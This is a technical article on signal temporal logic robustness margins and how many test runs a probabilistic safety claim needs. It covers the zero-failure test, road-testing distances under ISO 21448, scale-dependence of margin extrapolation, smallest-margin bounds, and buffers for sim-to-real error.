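# Signal temporal logic robustness margins and the number of samples a safety claim needs

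## Trajectory margins, failure probabilities and pass-or-fail testing

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for stating requirements on quantities that change over time, such as "for the next 10 seconds, the gap to the car ahead is at least 2 metres". Engineers use it to specify how robots, vehicles and circuits must behave, and software can check a recorded or simulated trajectory against the specification. The check can return a number as well as a yes or no. This number, called the robustness value or margin, is positive when the trajectory satisfies the requirement and negative when it violates it. Its magnitude grows as the trajectory moves away from the boundary between satisfaction and violation.

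Safety claims about such systems are often claims about probability, for example that fewer than one journey in 10,000 will end in a violation. Engineers usually support such a claim by running the system many times and counting the failures, which ignores the margins. Suppose that two controllers each pass 1,000 runs out of 1,000, one with a wide margin every time and the other only barely. It is natural to trust the first controller more, but it is harder to establish whether its wider margins let an engineer guarantee the same bound on the failure probability with fewer runs than counting needs.

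### A braking controller and its specification

In this example, a neural network operates the brakes of a car following another car. A run is one simulated or real trajectory of the whole system (the network, both cars and the road), with the starting speeds, the starting gap, the grip of the road and how hard the leading car brakes all drawn at random. The network must keep the gap at 2 metres or more for 10 seconds.

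Ideally, engineers would prove that the network always does this, but Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) report in *Closing the Loop* that even the best verification tools cannot yet handle networks as large, and physics as nonlinear, as those in real autonomous systems. Engineers therefore often treat the controller as a black box and test it on sampled simulation runs. Corso, Moss and colleagues review the algorithms for this approach in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

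An STL formula starts from predicates. A predicate takes some real-valued function h of the system's state and requires h ≥ 0. For the braking controller h is the gap minus 2 metres. Larger formulas combine predicates with "not", "and" and "until", where "until" carries a time window. "Or", "eventually" and "always" are shorthand that one can build from those. The braking requirement is then

always[0,10] (gap − 2 ≥ 0).

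Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, credit signal temporal logic (STL) to Maler and Nickovic (2004) and its quantitative semantics to Donzé and Maler (2010). Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, had already developed the same idea for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL whose basic statements are about whether the signal lies in a given set.

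The margin ρ follows the structure of the formula. Each predicate contributes its own value of h, and each operator combines the values below it:

| Formula | Holds at time t when | Margin at time t |
|---|---|---|
| h ≥ 0 | h is zero or more at t | the value of h at t |
| not φ | φ fails at t | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | both hold at t | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| φ or ψ | at least one holds at t | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
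| always[a,b] φ | φ holds at every time from t+a to t+b | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over those times t′ |
| eventually[a,b] φ | φ holds at some time from t+a to t+b | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over those times t′ |
| φ until[a,b] ψ | ψ holds at some t′ from t+a to t+b, and φ holds from t to t′ | the maximum over t′ of: the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′ |

The margin of a whole run is the margin of its formula at time zero. (For continuous signals, infimum and supremum replace minimum and maximum.)

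Suppose the simulator records the gap four times during a run, at 9, 6, 3.4 and 5 metres. Subtracting the required 2 metres gives predicate values of 7, 4, 1.4 and 3. "Always" takes the minimum, so the margin of the run is 1.4 metres. If the requirement were that the gap is *eventually* at least 2 metres, the margin would be the maximum, 7 metres.

To illustrate "until", suppose the car's speed at the same four moments is 12, 8, 3 and 0 metres per second, and the gap must stay at 2 metres or more until the speed is at most 1. The speed predicate, 1 − speed ≥ 0, has the values −11, −7, −2 and 1, so it is positive only at the last moment. Up to then the gap predicate never fell below 1.4. The margin is the smaller of 1 and 1.4, which is 1. This number comes from the speed rather than the gap, which suggests that the size of a margin needs careful interpretation.

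*Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL* (Donzé, Ferrère and Maler, 2013) gives an algorithm for computing these margins whose running time grows linearly with the number of recorded points. An engineer who is already running simulations can therefore get the margins with little extra computation.

### What the sign settles

A run satisfies the formula if its margin is positive and violates it if the margin is negative. Fainekos and Pappas proved this for metric temporal logic, and Donzé and colleagues state it as a theorem for STL. A run with zero margin may satisfy or violate the formula. For example, when x is exactly 0, the predicate x ≥ 0 and its negation both have margin 0, but the predicate is true and its negation is false.

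Whether a score of zero counts as satisfying is a matter of convention, and papers differ. Scher, Sadraddini and colleagues (2022), in *Elliptical Slice Sampling for Probabilistic Verification of Stochastic Systems*, count zero as satisfying, while *Differentiable SpaTiaL* (2026), a work on robot manipulation, requires a strictly positive score. From here on, zero counts as satisfying. This fits the braking formula, since a run whose smallest gap is exactly 2 metres does keep a gap of at least 2 metres. The choice affects probabilities only if runs score exactly zero with positive probability.

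If a run satisfies its formula with margin ρ, any trajectory whose signals differ from the recorded ones by less than ρ at every moment is also guaranteed to satisfy it. In the four-point trace, the gap could have been up to 1.4 metres smaller throughout without a violation. Fainekos and Pappas show that for satisfied formulas built only from "always" and "and", such as this one, the margin is the exact distance to the nearest violating signal. For other formulas, it can understate that distance.

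But this guarantee covers only signals close to one recorded signal. A failure probability measures how often the controller, with a different leading car on a wetter road, will produce a signal far from the recorded one.

### From one margin to a failure probability

A run's margin is random because the conditions of the run are random. *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2013) formalizes this and gives an example in which the margins carry information that a pass count lacks. The example is a simulation of the Schlögl system, a small network of chemical reactions that settles at either a high or a low level. The formula requires the number of molecules of one species to reach 300 within 10 time units and then stay at or above 300 for 15 more.

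The estimated satisfaction probability over 10,000 runs was 0.4583, with an error of ±0.02 at 95% confidence. The distribution of the margins shows that the Schlögl system's runs split into clear passes and clear failures, with an average margin of about 170 molecules for satisfying runs and about −240 for violating runs. The probability alone could not show this split, because a system that hovers around 300 molecules and crosses that level by chance could have the same probability.

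So margins do hold extra information, but it may not cover the failures that a safety claim is about. More than half of the Schlögl runs failed, so the simulations showed the distribution of margins in detail on both sides of zero. The braking controller's failure probability, p, is the probability that a random run has a negative margin. When 1,000 runs all pass, they produce no negative margins, so the part of the distribution that determines p has not been observed.

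### The zero-failure test

Pass-or-fail counting avoids this problem because it doesn't use the shape of the distribution. The engineer picks a target ε, with the aim of claiming that p ≤ ε, and an error rate δ, the largest acceptable probability of certifying a controller with p > ε. The simplest procedure is to do n independent runs and certify the controller only if all of them pass.

To find n, suppose that the claim is false, so that p is greater than ε. A single run then passes with probability 1 − p, which is less than 1 − ε. All n runs pass with probability (1 − p)^n, which is less than (1 − ε)^n. If n is large enough that

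(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, or equivalently n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε),

then an unsafe controller gets through with probability at most δ.

For ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 29,955.8, so the test needs 29,956 runs without a failure. When δ = 0.05, n is about 3 divided by ε. Cutting δ to 0.01 raises the requirement to only 46,050 runs, whereas keeping δ at 0.05 and cutting ε to 10⁻⁵ raises it to 299,572. Quality engineers call this calculation the success run theorem. *Deriving the Success Run Theorem* (Jose, 2023) gives a common small case, in which 22 samples without a failure allow 90% confidence that a process is at least 90% reliable.

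At δ = 0.05, the 1,000 passes from the opening question support only the claim that p is at most about 0.003, a bound about thirty times weaker than one in 10,000. A controller that fails once in 10,000 runs on average would pass all 1,000 about 90% of the time, so its passing would provide little information. The bound is also the same for both controllers, because the test counts a run that clears the 2-metre line by 5 millimetres the same as one that clears it by 5 metres.

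The error rate δ limits the chance that an unsafe controller passes the test. It is not the probability that this particular controller is unsafe, which also depends on how common unsafe controllers were before testing. Nor does δ limit the chance that a safe controller is rejected. A controller with p = 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the target, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956 runs and so missing its certificate. Without further assumptions, though, no procedure can reliably certify a good controller with fewer runs.

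If k of n runs fail, the exact binomial upper bound on p is the value at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ. One failure in 29,956 runs gives a bound of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the target. An engineer can plan to tolerate one failure by scheduling about 47,400 runs instead, or two failures by scheduling about 63,000.

### The same reasoning on the road

Carmakers use this arithmetic to work out how far a test fleet must drive. ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise when a system's sensors or algorithms fall short even though nothing has broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the method for calculating the required distance in an annex of the standard.

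Their example is an automatic emergency braking system, and the hazard is that it brakes when there is nothing to brake for, so that the car behind runs into it. The engineers need an accepted rate for this event. The standard's example takes it from the rate of rear-end collisions among human drivers, which traffic statistics supply as collisions per year divided by distance driven per year. A safety factor can make it stricter. The required distance without a single event is

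distance = −ln(α) / accepted rate,

where α plays the part of δ. (The standard itself uses the letter α for the confidence, 1 − δ. Betschinske and colleagues point out the difference in a footnote, and anyone who mixes the two up will get a much shorter drive.) If the accepted rate were one event per million kilometres, then α = 0.05 would require about 3 million kilometres.

The derivation follows that of the zero-failure test, with kilometres in place of runs. It assumes that the number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare, independent events with a constant average rate. At the accepted rate, the probability of no event over a distance is e raised to minus the rate times the distance. Setting this equal to α and solving for the distance gives the formula. For small ε, (1 − ε)^n is almost equal to e^(−εn), so at 10⁻⁴ failures per run the road formula gives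 29,957 runs, within two of the exact count.

Betschinske and colleagues state that the formula assumes that events are independent, that their expected number grows in proportion to the distance, and that the test routes adequately cover the situations the system will meet in use. They also warn that if the system brakes wrongly before the distance is complete, the test has failed, and the team may not keep driving until the numbers improve.

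Suppose a team testing the braking controller plans 29,956 runs, sees one failure, and extends the test to about 47,400 runs, which would have been enough had it planned to allow one failure from the start. Each plan on its own has an error rate of 5%. Extending the test after a failure gives a controller with p just above 10⁻⁴ a second chance to pass, which raises the error rate to about 7.6%.

Betschinske and colleagues note that, for higher levels of automation, the same derivation leads to distances that are not feasible to drive. This is the practical reason to want more information from each kilometre or run than a pass or a fail.

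### Three grades of claim

Methods that use margins are meant to reduce these sample counts, but they offer different kinds of assurance. Many produce a result such as "p is below 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence", which doesn't show whether the 95% is justified.

A *finite-sample bound* has a stated confidence that holds at the actual number of runs, under stated assumptions. The zero-failure test and the exact binomial bound are of this kind, and so is the road distance if the Poisson assumptions hold. Margins can also have finite-sample bounds. *pacSTL* (2025) computes lower and upper limits for a formula's margin, with a probability guarantee derived from a data-driven estimate of the states the system can reach. If the simulator never produces a wet road, the zero-failure test still gives a valid bound, but it bounds the probability of failure in the simulator, not on real roads that are sometimes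 wet.

An *asymptotic interval* reaches its stated confidence only as the number of runs grows without limit. For example, the normal approximation adds and subtracts 1.96 times the estimated standard error from the observed failure rate to give a 95% interval. With 10,000 runs and a probability near one half, as in the Schlögl system, it works well and gives about ±0.01. It fails after 1,000 runs without a failure, because the observed rate and its estimated standard error are both zero and the interval for p contains only 0. Yet a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs on average would produce no failures in 1,000 runs about 37% of the time. The theorem behind the interval is correct, but it describes very large samples, and 1,000 runs is a small sample for rare failures.

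A *heuristic estimate* has no proven error rate at any sample size. When Donzé and colleagues presented their algorithm, they remarked that margins can increase confidence in testing with incomplete coverage if all the sampled behaviours satisfy the requirements robustly. This is sensible, and it is probably why 1,000 passes with large margins seem better than 1,000 narrow ones. But they did not say how much confidence to add. An engineer who chose an amount, say by counting every run with a margin above 1 metre as ten ordinary passes, would have no proven error rate for the resulting estimate. To get one, the engineer would need a reason to think that the margins above zero indicate how often a run's margin falls below zero.

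## What the size of a margin does and does not measure

The sign of a robustness margin shows whether the run satisfied the specification, and the size shows how much the signal can change without changing that verdict. Both readings follow from the definition of the margin. A third reading, that a controller with wide margins rarely fails, is a claim about a particular controller in particular conditions, and it may be false.

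Logicians make sure to prove the sign property when they define such scores for a new logic. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) does so for a more expressive relative of STL. Bartocci, Bortolussi and colleagues (2016), in *System Design of Stochastic Models using Robustness of Temporal Properties*, an extension of their 2013 paper, measure the tolerance as a change in the values of the predicate functions h, and stress that the choice of h is part of the specification. A speed limit of 30 metres per second, for example, allows h = 30 − v or h = 900 − v². Both are positive for exactly the same speeds, but at 29 metres per second the first gives a margin of 1 and the second a margin of 59, each a correct tolerance in its own units.

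To turn a tolerance into a probability, the engineer also needs to know how often the system produces changes of that size. Suppose margins are normally distributed across runs with an average of 1.4 metres. If the standard deviation is 1.4 metres, about 16% of runs fail, but if it is 0.2 metres, only about one in a trillion fails, even though the average margin is the same. The second figure depends on the distribution staying normal far beyond anything an engineer could observe.

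### Cases where margins mislead

For the braking controller, the margin under "always" depends only on the worst moment of the run. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, call this problem masking when other parts of the formula don't affect the score, and locality when a single time point sets it. The earlier run with gaps of 9, 6, 3.4 and 5 metres has a margin of 1.4, and so does a run with a gap of 3.4 metres at all four moments. If an independent, normally distributed disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.7 metres affected the gap at each moment, the first run would fail about 2.3% of the time and the second about 8.8%, because the second has a gap of 3.4 metres at four moments instead of one.

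When a specification has several parts, the margin can depend on the choice of units. Suppose the car must keep the gap at 2 metres or more and the closing speed at 10 metres per second or less. A run that clears these limits by 3 metres and 1.5 metres per second has a margin of 1.5, the smaller of the two numbers. If the engineer records the gap in kilometres, the same run has a margin of 0.003, which comes from the gap instead of the speed.

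Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, measured how much the choice of units matters for falsification, the search for an input that makes a system violate its specification. One of their requirements for a simulated automatic transmission was that the vehicle's speed and the engine's speed both stay below fixed limits for 30 seconds. They multiplied the vehicle's speed by a constant and adjusted its limit to match, so the same inputs caused a violation at every scale. For one version of this requirement, a standard tool that searches for low margins found a violation in 15 of 30 attempts in the original units. It succeeded in all 30 when they divided the speed by 100, and in none when they multiplied it by 10 or 1,000. Probably the larger speed values left the engine's term as the minimum almost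 everywhere, so the margin rarely reflected changes in the vehicle's speed. Their own method chooses one part of the formula at a time to try to violate, and it succeeded at least 27 times out of 30 at every scale.

Dividing margins by a common range does not solve this problem. In an example from *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a run meets a speed limit with 45 units to spare, but the engine's term widens the common range to 2,100. The scaled margin is about 0.02, which looks like a near miss even though the speed is far from its limit.

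Yes-or-no predicates can give many runs the same margin. When margins come from a continuous distribution, a run almost never has any particular value, so *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues, 2022) can disregard runs that score exactly zero. But engineers often code a yes-or-no condition as 1 or −1. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) gives the example of an airbag that must operate within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. An airbag that operates after 1 millisecond and one that operates after 9.99 both get a margin of 1, and one that misses the deadline gets −1, so the margin shows only whether the airbag met the deadline. If the braking specification also required a warning light to be on, every run that kept the light on and cleared the 2-metre line by a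 metre or more would have a margin of exactly 1. A run with the light off would score −1 or less, and no run would come close to failing because of the light.

The most serious case for a safety claim is a fault that gives no warning in the margins of other runs. Suppose that in one run out of 5,000 the braking network fails to detect the leading car and the car hits it, and that in all other runs the margin is between 3 and 8 metres. Then p is 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target of 10⁻⁴. There is still about an 82% chance that 1,000 runs will all have margins of at least 3 metres. A controller without the fault would produce the same margins, so no formula applied to them can distinguish the two controllers.

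This controller is invented, but the runs of the Schlögl system also split into clear passes and clear failures.

### Smoothed and averaged scores

Some of these problems come from the minimum and maximum in the definition, so researchers have tried replacing them, mainly to guide a search for a failure or for a controller that satisfies the specification. Gradient-based search repeatedly adjusts the inputs in the direction that changes the score fastest. That direction is undefined at the ordinary margin's corners, where the worst moment switches from one time to another.

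Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, describe the best-known replacement, which earlier researchers had introduced. For values a₁ to aₘ, it uses

smooth minimum = −(1/k) ln(e^(−ka₁) + … + e^(−kaₘ)),

smooth maximum = (1/k) ln(e^(ka₁) + … + e^(kaₘ)).

A larger k brings the smooth minimum and maximum closer to the true ones. Smoothing gives a search a gradient everywhere, but it loses the sign property because the smooth maximum can exceed the true maximum. For example, suppose the predicate of an "eventually" requirement has the value −0.1 at all four recorded moments. The run violates the requirement, but its smoothed score with k = 10 is about +0.04.

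Gilpin and colleagues keep the smooth minimum but replace the smooth maximum with an average weighted toward the largest values. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the new score never exceeds the true margin, provided that the formula applies "not" only to predicates (any STL formula can be rewritten this way). A positive score therefore proves that the run satisfies the formula, but a satisfying run is certain to score above zero only as k grows without limit. The smooth minimum can fall short of the true one by up to ln(m)/k, so a passing run that holds its gap at a steady 2.4 metres over 101 recorded moments scores about −0.06 when k = 10. The zero-failure test would remain valid on these scores, since every failing run would score below zero, but it would reject some controllers whose runs all passed. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic*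 (2023) offers a choice of two smooth minima and two smooth maxima.

Akazaki and Hasuo address masking more directly by adding averaged versions of the temporal operators to STL. Their averaged "eventually" takes the best value reached so far and averages it over the time window, so the airbag that operates after 1 millisecond scores 0.9 and the one that operates after 9.99 milliseconds scores 0.001. They have to score the positive and negative parts separately because, in a combined average, a good stretch could cancel a bad one, and a positive result would no longer prove that the run satisfied the formula.

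The extra information can help a search a great deal. In one of their tasks, the search had to find an input that shifts a simulated car into fourth gear within 4 seconds. With the ordinary yes-or-no margin, it failed in all 20 attempts. It succeeded in 17 after they added an averaged preference for staying out of fourth gear beyond the deadline, which gives the search a quantity to reduce gradually.

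The score that Mehdipour and colleagues propose keeps the sign property in both directions. They first normalise all values to lie between −1 and 1. For "always", if the formula fails at any moment, the score is the average over all moments, with those that pass counted as zero. If the formula holds throughout, they add 1 to each value, take the geometric mean of the results, and subtract 1. When the braking values are normalised by dividing them by 10 metres, the run with gaps of 9, 6, 3.4 and 5 metres scores about 0.37 and the run that stays at 3.4 metres scores 0.14, although both have the same ordinary margin.

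But it can no longer be read as a tolerance. A run whose gap is 11 metres at three moments and 2.01 metres at the other scores about 0.62, the highest of the three runs, although a change of little more than a centimetre would make it fail. This may be a good trade for designing a smooth-driving controller, but it is a poor one for finding near misses.

### Average margins and failure probabilities

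A controller with a higher average margin over many runs can still fail more often. Suppose that system A has a margin of 10 with probability 0.99 and −1 otherwise, and that system B always has a margin of 1. A's average margin is 9.89, but it fails in 1% of runs, while B never fails.

Bartocci and colleagues tested how closely the average margin correlates with the satisfaction probability in simulated biochemical systems. In the Schlögl system, they varied the number of molecules that the formula requires from 50 to 600 and estimated both quantities from 10,000 runs at each setting. The correlation was 0.84, and the points followed an S-shaped curve. When they varied the rate of one reaction instead, the correlation was 0.97 and the relationship looked linear. Their 2016 paper adds a model of the daily clock of a single-celled alga, where varying a time limit in the formula gave a correlation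 of 0.98.

These are strong correlations, but each compares versions of one system as one number changes, with probabilities large enough to estimate by counting. They are little evidence that average margins can distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻³ from one of 10⁻⁵, or rank two controllers of different design. Bartocci and colleagues themselves warn that the average margin can be large while the satisfaction probability is small. An identity in their papers explains why. If no run scores exactly zero,

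average margin = (1 − p) × (average over passing runs) + p × (average over failing runs).

For the Schlögl runs this is 0.455 × 169.9 − 0.545 × 239.5, or about −53 molecules. The average margin determines p only if the engineer also knows the separate averages for passing and failing runs. If a change to the system moves runs from one group to the other without changing either group's average, the overall average margin falls linearly as p rises, which may be why one of the correlations was so high. But after 1,000 passes, the engineer has no failing runs to average. The observed average margin is the average over passing runs, and solving the identity for p gives zero whatever the margins were.

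When Bartocci and colleagues used the average margin to choose a system's parameters, they also guarded against a low satisfaction probability. In the 2013 version, they searched for the reaction rate with the highest average margin but penalised any rate at which the satisfaction probability fell below 0.75. They estimated that probability in the usual way, by counting passes.

### The relabelling argument

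The trend in margins near zero depends on the scale used to measure them. This makes it difficult to extrapolate the trend to zero, even when doing so seems reasonable because margins below 2 metres are rare and margins below 1 metre are rarer still.

Applying an increasing function g with g(0) = 0 to every margin ρ preserves the sign of each margin and the order of the runs from worst to best. The same runs fail, so p is unchanged. Only the distances between the margins can change.

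Suppose an engineer knows exactly that P(ρ < 2) = 10⁻² and P(ρ < 1) = 10⁻³. The engineer plots the logarithm of the probability against the margin and extends a straight line through the two points to zero. The probability falls by a factor of ten for each metre the margin decreases, so the line gives p = 10⁻⁴. A colleague does the same with the square of the margin (with a minus sign for failing runs, to keep the order), which puts the points at 4 and 1. On this scale, the probability falls by a factor of ten over 3 units, and only 1 unit remains before zero, so the colleague's estimate is higher.

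| Scale | Position of the 10⁻² point | Position of the 10⁻³ point | Distance per factor of ten | Estimate of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √ρ | 1.414 | 1 | 0.414 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| ρ | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| ρ² | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The highest estimate is about 120 times the lowest. Sampling error plays no part in this, since the engineer knew both probabilities exactly. For a general power ρᵃ, the line gives

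log₁₀ p = −3 − 1/(2ᵃ − 1).

The estimate approaches 10⁻³ as a grows and 0 as a shrinks towards zero, so the engineer can get any answer between 0 and 10⁻³ by choosing the power. The engineer already knew that p was in this range, because every failing run has a margin below 1. The straight line does not narrow the range, and where the estimate falls within it depends on the choice of scale.

STL gives no reason to treat metres as the natural scale for the margin and other scales as contrived. If an engineer applies the same signed power to every predicate in a formula, each minimum and maximum selects the same term as before, and "not" still reverses the sign. The result is the ordinary STL margin of a formula that is true for exactly the same runs. Such a choice of scale arises easily in practice, as with the two versions of the speed limit, in v and in v². Engineers face the same question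 when they choose a near-miss measure for road vehicles, such as the distance or the time left before a collision.

There is sometimes a physical reason to prefer one scale. If the engineer knows that disturbances add directly to the gap, and knows their distribution in metres, then metres are the right units for the calculation. But the engineer has to get that knowledge of the disturbances from somewhere other than the margins. Counting passes and failures doesn't require it, because changing the scale doesn't change which samples pass.

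More careful methods of tail fitting have the same difficulty. Wadsworth, Tawn and Jonathan (2010), in *Accounting for choice of measurement scale in extreme value modeling*, found it in North Sea wave data. Designers of offshore structures want to know the 100-year wave height, which the sea should exceed about once a century. Wadsworth and colleagues fitted a standard formula for extremes to weekly maximum wave heights and got 14.66 metres, with a 95% interval from 13.63 to 16.35. When they fitted the same formula to the square of the height, which is proportional to the drag force on a fixed structure, and converted the answer back, they got 16.27 metres, with an interval from 14.51 to 18.92. The first fit implies that wave heights have an upper limit, and the second implies that they don't.

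When the heights do have an upper limit, squaring them should not, in theory, change the type of tail the formula finds as the amount of data grows. Wadsworth and colleagues point out that real datasets are finite, so the choice of scale still alters the fit. They therefore treat the power as another unknown and estimate it along with the rest of the formula. This accounts for uncertainty about the right power, but it can't account for a missed detection that has yet to occur in any run.

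## What margins can certify without assumptions about their distribution

Some claims about margins hold for any distribution of the margins and any scale the engineer uses. The simplest requires only the smallest margin in a batch of runs.

### The smallest margin in a batch

Suppose an engineer does n independent runs and the smallest margin is m. If ρ is the margin of a new run, then

P(ρ < m) ≤ ε with confidence at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n.

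To see why, let x be the ε-quantile of the margin, so that a run has a margin of at most x with probability at least ε and a margin below x with probability at most ε. The claim can be false only if m is greater than x, which requires all n runs to have margins above x. Each run has a margin above x with probability at most 1 − ε, so all n do with probability at most (1 − ε)^n.

For ε = 10⁻⁴ and 95% confidence this takes 29,956 runs, exactly as many as the zero-failure test. But the claim is stronger. If the braking controller's smallest margin over those runs is 0.8 metres, the engineer can say that at most one run in 10,000 brings the gap below 2.8 metres, not just below 2. (If m is negative, the bound is still valid but no longer shows that p ≤ ε.)

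An engineer who had picked 2.8 metres in advance could have made the same claim by counting passes against that stricter requirement. Picking a requirement after seeing the data usually raises the error rate, but it doesn't here because the proof covers every value that m could take. The bound also holds under any change of scale that keeps the order of the runs, because the same runs then lie below the smallest observed margin.

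A single outlier run can make m useless. The engineer can plan for this by doing about 47,400 runs. The same claim then holds for the second-smallest margin, for the same reason that a plan of that size can tolerate one failure.

Akella, Ahmadi and Ames (2022), in *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification*, derive the bound using scenario optimisation, which handles problems with too many constraints to list. The method imposes a random sample of the constraints, and a theorem limits how likely a new constraint is to rule out the solution. Here the problem is to find the smallest number that is at least as large as every possible value of −ρ. Each run contributes one constraint, so the solution is −m. Because the problem has only one unknown, the chance that a new run has more than probability ε of ruling out −m is at most (1 − ε)^n. Otherwise, −m is an upper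 bound on what finance calls the value-at-risk of −ρ at level ε, which is the smallest number that −ρ exceeds with probability at most ε.

Akella and colleagues tested their method on a simulation of the Robotarium, a robot laboratory at Georgia Tech. Three robots had to reach their goals within 30 seconds while staying at least 0.15 metres apart. From 500 runs, they could claim with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁶ that at most 2.75% of runs have a margin below 0.0103, the smallest they had seen. Of 20,000 further runs, 0.13% fell below it. They repeated the procedure 50 times, and the share of runs below that batch's smallest margin never exceeded 1.14%. With six robots and the same number of runs per batch, it never exceeded 1.46%.

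The smallest margin was much less stable. It fell to −2.26 in one of the 50 repeats, so that batch could not certify p ≤ 2.75%, although the first batch had certified it for the same system. The 2.75% bound also applies only to starting positions and goals drawn uniformly at random, which may not match how people use the robots.

Akella and colleagues emphasise that the number of runs needed does not grow with the number of robots. Pass-or-fail counting shares this advantage over methods that have to cover the space of starting conditions. The bound was also already known to statisticians. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, trace it to 1945 and treat the scenario result as a special case.

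If an engineer tests ten controllers and keeps the one with the largest minimum margin, that controller may owe its margin to luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer applies to it. One simple correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For ten candidates and a target failure probability of 10⁻⁴, this raises the requirement from 29,956 to 52,981 runs per controller.

Some published bounds on the same quantity need far more data. In *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022) define the "STL robustness risk" by applying a risk measure, such as value-at-risk, to the negative of the distance from a run to the nearest violating signal. That distance is hard to compute, so they use the ordinary margin instead. Since the margin never exceeds the distance, this can overstate the risk but not understate it.

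They compute a bound from N runs by taking the observed distribution of margins and allowing for a sampling error of √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) at every point. Their case study compares six routes for a hospital robot that must avoid two areas whose positions are uncertain. With 6,500 samples and δ = 0.001, three of the routes each had a margin of about 0.25 when the bound covered 95% of outcomes. At 97.5%, one route kept that margin, while the other two dropped to 0.19 and 0.15.

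The allowance in that study was about 0.024, almost as large as the 2.5% left in the tail. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 0.05, getting the allowance below 10⁻⁴ takes about 184 million runs. The formula uses the same allowance in the tail as in the middle of the distribution, where sampling error is much larger. The smallest-margin bound avoids this excess, so it is the better choice for a demanding target.

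### A buffer for errors in the simulator

Suppose that the predicate values in a real run never differ by more than Δ from those in a simulated run with the same conditions. Each minimum and maximum in the STL margin then also changes by at most Δ, so the real margin is at least ρ − Δ. If Δ ≤ m,

P(real run fails) ≤ P(ρ < Δ) ≤ P(ρ < m) ≤ ε.

If m = 0.8 metres and the simulated gap is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres, 29,956 simulated runs also certify the real car. A pass count against the 2-metre line could not do this. This is probably the most useful thing margins offer a practising engineer without assumptions about their distribution.

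Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, prove the corresponding result for value-at-risk and similar measures. If real and simulated trajectories always stay within Δ of each other, the risk rises by at most Δ. Finding Δ is difficult. They suggest computing it from Lipschitz constants, which limit how much each part of the system can amplify an error, but the resulting cap on the total error can grow very quickly. If each of 100 time steps can multiply the existing error by 1.1 and add a centimetre, the cap after 100 steps is about 1,380 metres. If each step instead shrinks the existing error to 0.9 of its size before adding a centimetre, the cap never exceeds 10 centimetres. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore get much tighter caps for systems in which disturbances die out.

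Their experiments test the buffer with measured values of Δ. In one, six neural networks steered a one-tenth-scale racing car down a hallway using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The researchers simulated 50,000 runs for each network with each of three sensor models: the one used in training, one that dropped five of the 21 beams, and one learned from real sensor data. They then calculated a margin that, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of runs exceed.

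All six networks had positive bounds with the training sensor, between 0.04 and 0.09 metres, and negative bounds with both other sensors. The network with the widest margin in training had the worst result on the learned sensor, and the best network on the learned sensor had ranked fifth in training. To measure Δ, the researchers ran the dropped-beam and learned sensors from the same starting conditions 5,000 times. For each network, the largest difference between paired trajectories was between 2.6 and 2.9, roughly 30 times the widest margin in training, so no margin of that size could absorb it.

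In the other experiment, four networks steered an underwater vehicle along a pipeline. Cleaveland and colleagues did 5,000 runs per network on a simplified model and 300 on a detailed physics engine. This time, the networks that did well on the simplified model also did well on the physics engine, and the 90% margins of the two best fell only from about 10 to about 8. But the largest differences between paired trajectories ranged from 20 to 41, so the worst-case calculation could not certify any of the four networks, including three that looked safe when tested directly. By the researchers' own formula, 300 runs are too few for a 95% bound at this level, because the allowance for sampling error is about 0.16, which exceeds the 0.1 left in the tail, so the physics-engine figures are safer to read as estimates.

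The difference in some runs may also exceed the largest one observed. If it exceeds Δ in a fraction η of runs, the bound on real failures becomes ε + η. Showing by sampling that η ≤ 10⁻⁴, with 95% confidence and no further assumptions, takes 29,956 pairs of runs, each including one run on the real system. An engineer who could do that many real runs could count the real failures directly. The buffer therefore saves real runs only if Δ comes from physics, component tolerances or other knowledge of the simulator's errors.

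In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) try to make the measurement easier by comparing single time steps instead of whole runs. They start the hardware and the model from the same randomly chosen state, give both the same command, and record how far apart they are one time step later. They take the largest discrepancy from N comparisons. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the probability that a new comparison exceeds this discrepancy is at most ε. They then add random disturbances up to this size to the model and verify the controller on the disturbed model, using the smallest-margin bound. Controllers that passed worked on the Robotarium's robots and on a four-legged robot without tuning.

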